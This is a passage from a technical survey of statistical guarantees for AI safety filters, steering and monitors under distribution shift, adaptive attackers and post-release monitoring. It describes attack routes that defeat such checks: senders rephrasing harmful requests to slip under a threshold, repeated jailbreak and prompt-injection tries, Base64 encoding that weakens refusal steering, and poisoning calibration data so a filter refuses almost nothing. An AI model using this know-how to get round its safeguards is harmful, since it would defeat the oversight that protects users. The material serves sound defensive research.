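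Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each class still holds when the proportions of the classes change. An increase in attacks doesn't affect the false-refusal rate of a fixed threshold, because that rate is measured only on harmless requests. It does affect joint rates, such as the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and carried out. If harmful actions grow from 5% to 10% of proposals and the system still lets the same fraction of them through, the joint rate doubles.

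A new model version is often easier to handle than new users, because the developer can run the old calibration prompts through it. For a classifier that reads only prompts, the developer recalculates the scores of the same labelled cases. If the measure steers the model or reads its replies, the developer has to generate new replies and label them. This recalibrates the measure for the new version without estimating ε, but it still assumes that users' prompts haven't changed.

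### Why the distance is hard to estimate

Two samples of conversations almost never contain the same text, so comparing them directly can't show how similar their distributions are. A developer can instead train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right (1 + ε)/2 of the time, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions. High accuracy therefore proves that ε is large, but low accuracy doesn't prove that ε is small, since a better classifier might succeed. This means the method gives only a lower limit on ε, while the guarantee needs an upper limit.

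A bound based on the distance between whole texts can also be far too high. If the classifier that identified the sources of Bista and colleagues' emails were also 97.7% accurate on two equally large collections of legitimate email, ε would be at least 95%, and the bound for a 1% budget would be about 96%. The highest rate the researchers measured after changing collections was 2.1%.

A threshold uses only a case's score, so ε can be the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of scores, which is often much smaller than the distance between the distributions of inputs. For example, if a company's customers start writing about different products, the scores won't change if the classifier ignores product names.

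Even so, the operator would need the scores of harmless deployment cases, and deployment traffic has no labels. Estimating the distance precisely would also take about 74,000 cases. That is the sample size at which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the sample's cumulative score curve is within half a percentage point of the true one. An operator who could label that many new cases would do better to recalibrate, which takes far fewer.

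### Giving recent cases more weight

When traffic changes gradually, older calibration cases are less like future ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the operator give each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high as the new case) / (1 + total weight of all calibration cases).

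If the measure acts when p ≤ α, its false-refusal rate is at most α plus

(w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after case i and the new case are swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution, so every Dᵢ is 0 and the measure meets its budget for any weights. If the cases are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ, where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

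A natural choice is to multiply the weight by a constant γ for each step back in time. Suppose a company labels 100 harmless requests a week and calibrates on the latest 2,000. Traffic drifts steadily, so each additional week of age adds at most 0.1 percentage points to dᵢ. The table shows how γ affects the bound on the excess. The effective sample size, calculated with a formula explained below, is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision.

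| γ | Largest excess over α | Effective sample size | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 2.0% | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 1,520 | 0.12% |
| 0.995 | 0.4% | 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 200 | just over 1% |

At γ = 0.995, a request from a week ago has a weight of about 0.61, and one from ten weeks ago has less than 0.01. The bound on the excess falls by four-fifths, but so does the effective sample size, so the threshold varies more by chance. At γ = 0.99, no p-value can be as low as 1%, so a measure with a 1% budget would never act.

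Barber and colleagues tested their weighted method on Australian electricity data, where usage patterns change over time. They aimed for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below this rate over a substantial period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

After a sudden change, recency weights help only once the calibration set includes post-change cases. If every calibration case predates the change, each differs from new cases by the same ε. The weighted bound then allows an excess of up to about 2ε, which is weaker than the simple bound of ε.

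Farinhas and colleagues extend the weighted method to conformal risk control. For a loss that never rises with λ, the operator chooses the smallest λ for which

(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ α.

If the losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most α plus B times the same weighted average of the Dᵢ. The weights also increase the allowance for the unseen case. In the example with γ = 0.995 and B = 1, this allowance is 0.5%, half of a 1% budget.

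They also explain why exponentially decaying weights are reasonable. Minimising the bound on the excess alone would set every calibration weight to zero and discard the data, so they add a term that favours evenly spread weights. If the distance grows steadily with age, the best compromise is exponential decay. But this doesn't determine γ, and the distances are usually unknown. If a developer assumes a drift of 0.1 points a week, the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

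### Weighting inputs by how common they have become

If the developer can estimate how the inputs have changed, weights can correct for the change instead of only limiting its cost. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of input x in deployment) / (probability of input x at calibration).

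The p-value formula stays the same, except that the new case's weight, w(x), replaces each 1. If the ratios are exact and the calibration cases and the new case are independent, the average guarantee again holds at α, with no added term.

In the biology example, biology questions rise from 5% to 20% of requests, so each has a weight of 4. Other questions fall from 95% to 80%, so each has a weight of about 0.84. If 100 of 2,000 harmless calibration cases are about biology, they now make up a fifth of the total weight, which matches their share of requests in deployment.

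The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that inputs change in frequency but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a request for a virus's genome must be as likely to be harmful in deployment as it was during calibration. The assumption fails if the company changes its definition of harm, or if most of the people asking the same question now have different intentions that the input doesn't reveal.

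When the assumption holds, the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic and still use them to calibrate on harmless cases alone. This works because the likelihood ratio among harmless cases is w(x) times a constant, and the constant cancels in the p-value. The harmless calibration cases must be a fair sample of the harmless inputs in the older traffic.

Weighting can't correct for inputs that never occurred at calibration, because the ratio of their deployment frequency to their calibration frequency is infinite. For example, if all the calibration conversations were in English, reweighting them can't help estimate how often a filter wrongly flags conversations in Swahili.

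**Effective sample size.** Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer cases. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

When biology grows to 20% of requests, the weights of the 2,000 cases sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to about 2,947, so the effective sample size is about 1,357. If biology grew to 50%, each biology question would have a weight of 10 and the effective sample size would fall to 380. The standard deviation of the true false-refusal rate under a 1% budget would then be about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 2,000 equally weighted cases. The formula for effective sample size is an approximation and not part of the proof.

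Developers can estimate the ratios used as weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of coming from deployment, the input's weight is q/(1 − q), up to a constant that cancels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits of the data, they created a shift by resampling the test cases so that some conditions became more common. They aimed for prediction intervals that missed the true value 10% of the time.

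| Method | Test data | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 9.8% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 17.8% |
| True weights | Shifted | 9.2% |
| Estimated weights | Shifted | 9.0% |

With true weights, the miss rate varied more between splits than it did without a shift. It varied by almost the same amount when unweighted calibration used a sample of the effective size, which supports the effective-size approximation.

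This test was easier than most safety applications. Each input had only five variables, and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift the researchers had created. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Conversations can differ in far more ways, and small errors in a probability near 1 cause large errors in the weight.

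Wrong weights correct for a shift to some other distribution, Q̂, instead of the true one, Q. If the developer estimated the weights on separate data, the false-refusal rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between Q̂ and Q. Weighting is therefore worthwhile if it brings the calibration data closer to deployment, but the remaining distance is again hard to measure. If there was no shift to begin with, poor weights can introduce one. Barber and colleagues' fixed weights avoid this problem because they keep the guarantee whenever the data are exchangeable.

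Estimation is easier when the shift can be described by a few categories, such as language or topic. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the mix of inputs within each category hasn't changed, the ratio for the category is enough. The operator then needs to know only how common each category is, as in the biology example.

**Prompt Risk Control.** Prompt Risk Control (Zollo et al., 2023), a framework for choosing a model's prompt, gives high-probability bounds rather than the average guarantee of weighted p-values. It handles covariate shift by rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration case with probability w(x) divided by the largest possible weight. If the weights are exact, the kept cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so an operator could also use them for Learn Then Test.

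Rejection sampling discards a lot of data. When the largest weight is 4, as it is if biology grows to 20% of requests, rejection sampling keeps about 500 of 2,000 cases. When the largest weight is 10, it keeps about 200, which is too few to certify a 1% budget with 95% confidence.

### Email from another source

Bista and colleagues measured false-refusal rates on legitimate emails from a new source, with a budget of 1% throughout. BERT's rate of 2.1% was the highest of the five tested. The two sources were Enron, which contains only the text of each email, and SpamAssassin, which also includes full headers. The last column shows the false-refusal rate when the calibration and test emails came from the same source.

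| Scorer | Calibrated on | Tested on | False refusals | Same-source false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Enron | SpamAssassin | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | SpamAssassin | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | Enron | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Two of the five rates exceeded the budget. BERT's 2.1% is about 17 of 801 emails, while the budget allowed 8. Chance in the test sample alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large, although an unlucky calibration set may have contributed.

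The results for Claude and GPT-4o probably depend on how few distinct scores each model gave. Claude's false-refusal rate on each test collection was the same whichever collection the researchers calibrated on, as it would be if both led to the same threshold. GPT-4o's rates match the two thresholds described earlier. The looser threshold flagged 0.8% of SpamAssassin emails, so calibration on SpamAssassin allowed it, but it flagged 1.7% of Enron emails. Calibration on Enron required the stricter threshold, which flagged almost nothing in either collection. The shift from SpamAssassin to Enron was therefore harmful while the reverse shift was harmless, although the total variation distance is the same in both directions.

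### Guardrail confidence on unfamiliar data

Companies may be unable to label new traffic because privacy rules prevent staff from reading it. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a separate model could estimate the probability that a safety classifier's decision is correct. They used three open-weight classifiers and 13 datasets, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and ordinary questions. They trained the separate model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set once.

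The estimated probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. In the best combination, Phi-4 judged the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and its estimates differed from the observed accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points. In the worst combination, the gap was 35 points. If an operator accepted every decision with an estimated 95% chance of being correct, far more than 5% of those decisions could therefore be wrong.

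The ranking of decisions was more reliable. For the best combination, a randomly chosen correct decision received a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. By accepting only the highest-scoring decisions, the researchers could keep 24% to 36% of each classifier's decisions with an error rate of at most 10%.

However, they found those cutoffs using the correct labels of the test data. An operator without labels from deployment would know which decisions were more trustworthy but not where to set the cutoff. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing it based on measured error rates, not the probabilities. A small labelled sample from the new source could therefore be enough to reuse an existing scorer, because only the cutoff would need to change.

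### Steering under altered prompts

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering coefficient chosen on ordinary prompts still works when the prompts change. They used held-out data to choose one coefficient for each model and method, then kept it fixed. On questions with two possible answers, they measured the probability of the answer that showed the target behaviour. For refusal, they compared two steering methods on four models under every change. The table gives the probability after each change as a percentage of the original probability.

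| Change to the prompt | Range across the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a role in an official evaluation | 92% to 117% |
| Labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 92% to 105% |
| Translating the question into Chinese | 85% to 103% |
| Ordering the model to take a particular standpoint | 77% to 103% |
| Encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits | 64% to 83% |

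Ding and colleagues require the probability of the refusing answer to stay at or above 80% of its original value under every change to the input. Seven of the eight combinations of model and steering method failed. Base64 encoding caused the largest drop, or tied for the largest, in all eight. But the probability under Base64 was between 46% and 51%, about what guessing would give, so the models may have been unable to read the questions. Gemma 7B with one steering method was the only combination to pass, even though its probability fell to 48%, lower than in some that failed. It passed because its original probability was only 58%, and 48% is more than 80% of that.

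These percentages also combine the effect of steering with the model's own tendency to refuse. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering raised the probability of refusal from 62% to 66% in English, and translation into Chinese reduced the steered model's probability to 56%. The stress-test tables include no results for unsteered models, so they don't show whether steering stopped working or the model itself refuses less in Chinese.

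A percentage above 100 can also be a problem. Giving Llama 2 13B a role raised its probability of refusal from 75% to 88% under one steering method. If harmless requests showed a similar rise, a coefficient calibrated to limit false refusals would exceed its error limit, while one calibrated to limit missed harms would have a lower error rate than before. An operator who expects role prompts or Chinese questions therefore needs both harmless and harmful examples of them in the calibration set. Raj's results on written replies suggest that those examples should also use the same answer format as deployment.

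## When users or attackers respond to the setting

The choice of λ can change the requests a system receives. A user learns from each refusal which side of the threshold a request fell on, so users can discover roughly where the threshold lies even if the developer never publishes it. Some then rephrase their requests, some leave, and attackers search for requests that pass. Statisticians call this effect of the deployed setting on the distribution of inputs performativity.

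Error rates can change even without attackers. Suppose a classifier refuses 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, or 1%, each from a different user. If all 100 users try again once and the classifier refuses half of the new attempts, it has refused 150 of 10,100 harmless requests, or about 1.5%. If 60 of them leave the service instead, the rate falls to about 0.4%, although the classifier is no better.

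A developer can slow this learning by hiding the intervention. According to the thezvi blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development through steering vectors and altered prompts, without telling the user. After heavy criticism, it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and users now see when the system switches them to a weaker model. Secrecy also makes errors harder to count, because users can't report a wrong intervention they don't know about.

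### A safe threshold that becomes unsafe

Suppose a system refuses requests that score above λ, and the developer wants to miss at most 5% of harmful ones. In the old data, the share of harmful requests scoring at most x is x². The developer therefore sets λ to 0.224, whose square is 5%. (The example ignores sampling error.)

Senders then learn to rephrase a harmful request to lower its score by 0.1, and they do so whenever that lets the request pass. As a result, 10.5% of harmful requests now pass, namely all those that originally scored up to 0.324. The developer can recalibrate on the rephrased requests, but senders then adapt to the new threshold.

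| Calibration | Threshold λ | Missed harm in the data used | Missed harm after senders adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.224 | 5% | 10.5% |
| Second | 0.168 | 5% | 7.2% |
| Third | 0.141 | 5% | 5.8% |
| Limit after many rounds | 0.124 | 5% | 5% |

The system exceeds its budget in every round before the limit. The total variation bound still holds for each threshold, but ε now depends on λ, and the developer can't measure ε before deployment.

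### Performative risk control

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead start with a cautious setting and relax it until they reach the final one. In their method, a larger λ is more cautious. D(λ) is the distribution of cases after people have responded to λ, and R(λ₁, λ) is the average loss at setting λ on cases from D(λ₁). The operator needs R(λ, λ) to be at most α, so that the setting is safe for the cases that arrive in response to it.

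The loss on each case must be continuous in λ and never rise with it, and the safest setting must have a loss of zero. For missed harm, sending every request to a human reviewer could be such a setting. The method also assumes limited sensitivity: for any fixed λ, changing the deployed setting from λ₁ to λ₂ moves the distribution of losses by at most γ|λ₁ − λ₂|. The measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. An average can't change by more than this distance, so

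|R(λ₁, λ) − R(λ₂, λ)| ≤ γ|λ₁ − λ₂|.

The procedure then works in rounds.

1. The operator deploys the safest setting and collects n labelled cases.
2. If λ₀ is the current setting, the operator chooses the smallest λ, up to λ₀, for which r(λ) + c + τ(λ₀ − λ) ≤ α. Here r(λ) is the average loss at λ on the latest cases, c allows for sampling error, and τ is a value that the operator believes is at least γ. If no λ qualifies, the operator keeps λ₀.
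3. The operator deploys the new setting, collects new cases and repeats the second step, stopping when the change in λ is smaller than a size fixed in advance.

For example, with α = 5%, c = 1% and τ = 1, relaxing the setting by 0.02 reserves two percentage points for people's reactions, so the average loss at the new setting, measured on the current cases, can be at most 2%.

The proof adds up the same terms. Once people respond to the new λ, the risk is at most R(λ₀, λ) + γ(λ₀ − λ). With high probability, R(λ₀, λ) is at most r(λ) + c, and γ is at most τ, so the total is at most α. The operator calculates c with δ divided by the maximum number of rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting deployed is within budget. Li and colleagues also prove that the final risk is at least α − Δα, so the procedure doesn't stop at a needlessly cautious setting. Here Δα = 2τΔλ + 2c, where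 Δλ is the stopping size.

Small budgets make the method slow, because no step can be larger than α/τ. With a 1% budget and τ = 1, moving λ from 1 to 0.5 takes at least 50 rounds, each with newly labelled cases. The operator also has to guess γ, and if the guess is too low, the proof no longer applies. D(λ) depends only on the current setting, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep learning while λ stays the same. If one of them publishes a way past the measure, many requests may start getting past it at once.

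The experiments used real credit data with simulated reactions. A model estimated each applicant's risk of serious delinquency, and the lender approved low-risk applicants automatically and sent the rest to a human. The loss was 1 when the lender automatically approved someone who became delinquent. Simulated applicants lowered their risk scores by 0.3 when this would get them approved. Li and colleagues set α to 30%, δ to 10% and n to 2,000, and calculated that γ was at most 1.38. The final risk stayed at or below α when τ was at least 1.38, and also when τ was 0.5, 0.8 or 1. When τ was 0.2, the procedure failed more often than δ allows.

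This budget was loose because about 43% of applicants in the test were delinquent. The lender could approve roughly 70% of them before approved delinquent applicants reached the limit of 30% of all applicants. In a second experiment, with only 6.4% delinquent, the researchers limited the average of the worst 10% of losses (CVaR) and used 10,000 cases per round.

### When feedback is too strong

A developer who keeps retraining a model may eventually reach a stable point, where the model fits the behaviour it causes. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study what conformal prediction can guarantee at such a point. They define a sensitivity L such that the total variation distance between the data distributions that result from two models is at most L times the distance between the models.

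Feedback magnifies estimation errors. Suppose an outcome has probability a + Lθ when the model predicts θ. The stable prediction is then a/(1 − L), so a one-point error in a shifts it by two points at L = 0.5 and ten points at L = 0.9. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so matching the precision possible without feedback takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. In the paper's simulations, a fitted line gives about 200 cases at L = 0 and 1,300 at L = 0.7 for the same precision.

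Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L, the strength of the feedback, is 1 or above, no method with a finite sample can both guarantee the target rate in every such environment and rule out at least one label. More data can't solve this problem, so they recommend weakening the feedback. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores, so feedback is strongest when many people score near the threshold.

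The critical value of 1 depends on the scale used to measure the distance between models, so an operator can't apply it directly to an arbitrary classifier score. It also doesn't rule out performative risk control, in which the operator chooses where to stop and doesn't have to keep retraining until the model stabilizes.

### Which guarantee each change threatens

A false-refusal bound covers only harmless requests, so it would still hold even if attackers rewrote every harmful request so that it passed. Bista and colleagues point out that such attacks reduce detection, while poisoned calibration data and changes among legitimate inputs threaten the guarantee itself. A bound on missed harm covers only harmful requests, so attackers can break it by rewriting those requests, but changes among harmless requests don't affect it. The table applies when the operator calibrates each bound on its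 own class of cases.

| Change | False-refusal bound | Missed-harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers rewrite harmful requests | Holds | May fail |
| Harmless users rephrase, leave or change topics | May fail | Holds |
| Someone tampers with harmless calibration cases | May fail | Holds |
| Someone tampers with harmful calibration cases | Holds | May fail |

Tampering can also make a measure useless without breaking its guarantee. In the earlier example with 2,000 harmless calibration cases and a 1% budget, the conformal threshold was the 20th-highest score. If someone adds 20 cases with extremely high scores and harmless labels, the threshold rises to match them. The system then refuses almost nothing, which satisfies the false-refusal budget. Doubling the false-refusal rate by adding cases would take far more of them, about 2,000 with low scores. Deleting the 20 highest scores from the original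 set would also nearly double the rate.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) defends against corrupted calibration data by calibrating on separate subsets and taking a majority vote, since one bad case can corrupt only one subset. The defence needs a lot of data. A 1% error budget requires at least 99 cases per subset, so 2,000 cases make at most 20 subsets, and the vote could withstand at most nine corrupted ones.

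### What a rate means over many tries

If a system misses a share q of harmful requests and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one miss in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 1% and k = 100, this probability is 63%. Keeping it below 1% over 100 tries would require a q of about 0.01%.

The formula is correct for 100 unrelated requests drawn at random from the harmful population, but not for 100 tries at the same request, because some requests almost never succeed and others succeed quickly. If try i has its own probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ) (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

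Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how success rates vary between requests with a beta distribution. If its parameters are a and b, the average single-try rate is a/(a + b), and the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is

1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When a = 1, this simplifies to N/(b + N). The table compares three populations with the same single-try rate.

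| Variation between requests | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate (a = 1, b = 99) | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Large (a = 0.1, b = 9.9) | 1% | 22% | 37% |

The easiest requests succeed early, so the remaining ones are harder. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why average success grows slowly with repeated tries, even though each task's chance of failing every try shrinks exponentially.

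Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, showed a similar slowdown in a security benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100.

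An operator can't treat this slowdown as a safety margin, because attackers who learn from refusals may do better on later tries. Comparing attacks by their single-try success rates can also rank them wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng, Liu and colleagues found that one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often within 15 tries. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

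Rare failures are also easy to miss in small tests. Jones and colleagues used 900 test requests to forecast the highest success probability among 90,000 requests, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are not guaranteed bounds, and they assume that attackers don't adapt and new requests come from the same distribution as the test requests.

### What an operator can still claim

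For ordinary traffic, an operator can still bound the false-refusal rate on harmless requests like those in the calibration set. An operator who knows how harmful requests arise in that traffic can also bound missed harm, but that bound doesn't cover anyone trying to defeat the measure.

To account for attackers, the operator can specify their skills, tools and number of tries, and treat each full series of tries, or campaign, as one case. The loss is 1 if any try succeeds. Tries within a campaign may depend on one another, as long as the campaigns are independent. The minimum sample sizes given earlier then apply to the number of campaigns. If 59 campaigns of 100 tries each all fail, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such campaigns would succeed.

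Anthropic reports giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment in its tests of browser agents. For Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without additional safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. These are shares of attacks, so they don't show how many environments had at least one success and aren't comparable with the 63% above. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Like the vulnerability counts described earlier, this doesn't establish an upper bound on other attackers' success rate.

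A worst-case bound holds for every change to a request within stated limits. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) obtains such a bound by giving each calibration case its worst score under any change on a fixed list. For missed harm, this is the lowest danger score among the listed rewrites of the request. The operator then applies the usual ranking rule to these scores. If the original requests are exchangeable, on average at most a share α of new harmful requests will pass, whichever listed rewrite each sender uses.

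In a test on spam, the researchers wanted their prediction sets to include the correct label 90% of the time. Under simulated rewriting, sets from ordinary calibration included it 15% of the time, and those from the worst-case method 91%. But the worst-case method's sets contained 1.06 more labels on average. Only two labels were possible, so most of these sets probably contained both and did not show which was correct. With a model trained to account for rewriting, the increase was 0.38 labels.

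The guarantee can fail when people put in more effort than the list allows. In the earlier refusal example, the operator could subtract 0.1 from every harmful score to reach the safe threshold of 0.124 in one step. If senders could in fact lower their scores by 0.2, the system would again miss 10.5% of harmful requests.

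## Monitoring errors and adjusting the setting after release

Drift or attackers' effort may exceed any assumed limit, so an operator has to keep measuring errors after release. The operator can use live data to detect when a setting no longer meets its budget, and some methods also use live data to change the setting automatically. Both uses involve checking the data many times, but an ordinary statistical test is valid for only one check.

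### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a screen's true false-refusal rate is exactly 1%, the maximum allowed. Each week, the operator labels a new sample of harmless requests and runs a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Pooling all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated streams of random values with a mean of 0.6 and calculated the usual lower confidence bound on the mean, which should be above the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been above the true mean at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

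The operator could divide the 5% among the tests, giving the i-th test a fraction 6/(π²i²) of it, so that the fractions add up to 1. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because it doesn't account for the fact that successive tests share most of their data and so their errors tend to coincide. In the same simulations, a bound designed for continuous monitoring was tighter at every sample size considered.

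### Building a monitor

Such a bound can come from an imaginary bet. The operator starts with a capital of 1 and, after each labelled harmless request, multiplies it by

1 + b(x − α),

where x is 1 if the system refused the request and 0 if not. The stake b must be between 0 and 1/α, and the operator must choose it before seeing x. If the true false-refusal rate is at most α, the capital doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator looks.

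With α = 1% and b = 1/0.99, each false refusal doubles the capital and each correct decision reduces it by about 1%. On average, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 850 labelled requests if the true rate is 2%, and after roughly 130 if it is 5%.

The same betting method gives a running lower bound on the error rate. The operator bets against every possible rate at once, each with its own capital, and rules out a rate once its capital reaches 1/δ. The bound is the lowest rate that remains. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds in their monitor.

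1. Before release, the operator uses held-out labelled cases to calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate, with failure probability δ₁.
2. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in the error rate that doesn't call for a response.
3. After release, the operator updates the lower bound Lₜ on the new error rate as labels arrive, with failure probability δ₂ over the whole period.
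4. The monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ exceeds U + ε.

If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. An operator with a fixed error budget can replace U + ε with α. The tolerance ε lets the monitor ignore shifts that change the inputs but not the errors. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas calibrated an image classifier that lists possible labels so that, with 95% confidence, it omits the correct one at most 10% of the time. They then added fog to the images at three strengths. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

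The betting bound assumes a constant error rate after release. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which covers the average rate since release. That average can be slow to reflect a change. If the false-refusal rate is 0.5% for the first 10,000 requests and then jumps to 2%, the average doesn't reach 1% until another 5,000 requests have arrived. To detect changes faster, the operator can start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. This guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 0.1%, that is 1,000 labelled cases.

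An alarm is strong evidence that errors have increased, but silence may only mean that the monitor has too few labels.

### Monitoring with few labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace fresh labels with an error estimator, a second model that predicts from each input how large the main model's error will be. Using labelled data from before release, they choose a cutoff so that at most 20% of the cases the estimator flags really have low error. After release, they rely on the inequality

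share of cases with high error ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly.

The operator can observe the share flagged but not the share flagged wrongly. The method assumes that the share flagged wrongly, averaged over the period since release, never exceeds its value in the earlier data. If this assumption is true, the false-alarm guarantee holds without new labels.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on US census data by training an income classifier in each state and applying it to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Alarms came an average of 427 cases after the shift. A simpler monitor, which averaged the estimated errors, detected 1%. On artificial shifts, the two monitors detected 83% and 67% respectively, but the researchers scored each monitor against a version of itself with true labels, so the two percentages are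 based on different sets of shifts.

The assumption could easily fail for a safety classifier. The estimator might rate a new topic as difficult even though the classifier handles it well, which would cause false alarms. Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't ensure detection, because a new jailbreak that neither model detects would raise no alarm.

Prediction-powered monitoring instead combines a few true labels with many labels from a model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in each round as

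η × (judged rate on unlabelled cases) + (true rate on labelled cases) − η × (judged rate on labelled cases),

where the operator sets the weight η from earlier rounds. Suppose η = 1 and a model judge finds errors in 3.0% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. On 500 other replies, it finds errors in 3.4%, while people find them in 2.0%. The estimate is 3.0% + 2.0% − 3.4%, or 1.6%.

The judge's mistakes cancel on average, however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same round's traffic. This holds even if the judge's accuracy changes between rounds, because every round includes some true labels. A poor judge adds noise, and the method then lowers η.

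The savings in the experiments were modest. Each round supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at round 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about round 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about round 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. For a small language model that received harder questions from round 200, the average error passed the limit at round 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about round 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about round 530. With a better judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about round 450. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer.

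### Errors the operator never sees

These monitors need labels for a fair sample of decisions, but the system's own decisions affect which labels arrive. When a filter blocks a reply or an agent abandons an action, nobody learns what would have happened, so statisticians call the feedback censored. If a screen reads only prompts, a reviewer can still judge whether a refused request was harmless. When the system misses a harmful reply, the reply is available to review, but nobody checks it unless someone complains.

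Ignoring censoring can make a system steadily more restrictive. Suppose an operator recalibrates a screen every week with a 1% budget, using only harmless requests that the screen let through. These requests all scored at or below the current threshold, so the new threshold refuses 1% of them on top of those already refused. After 52 weeks, the screen refuses about 41% of harmless requests, although each calibration appeared to meet the budget.

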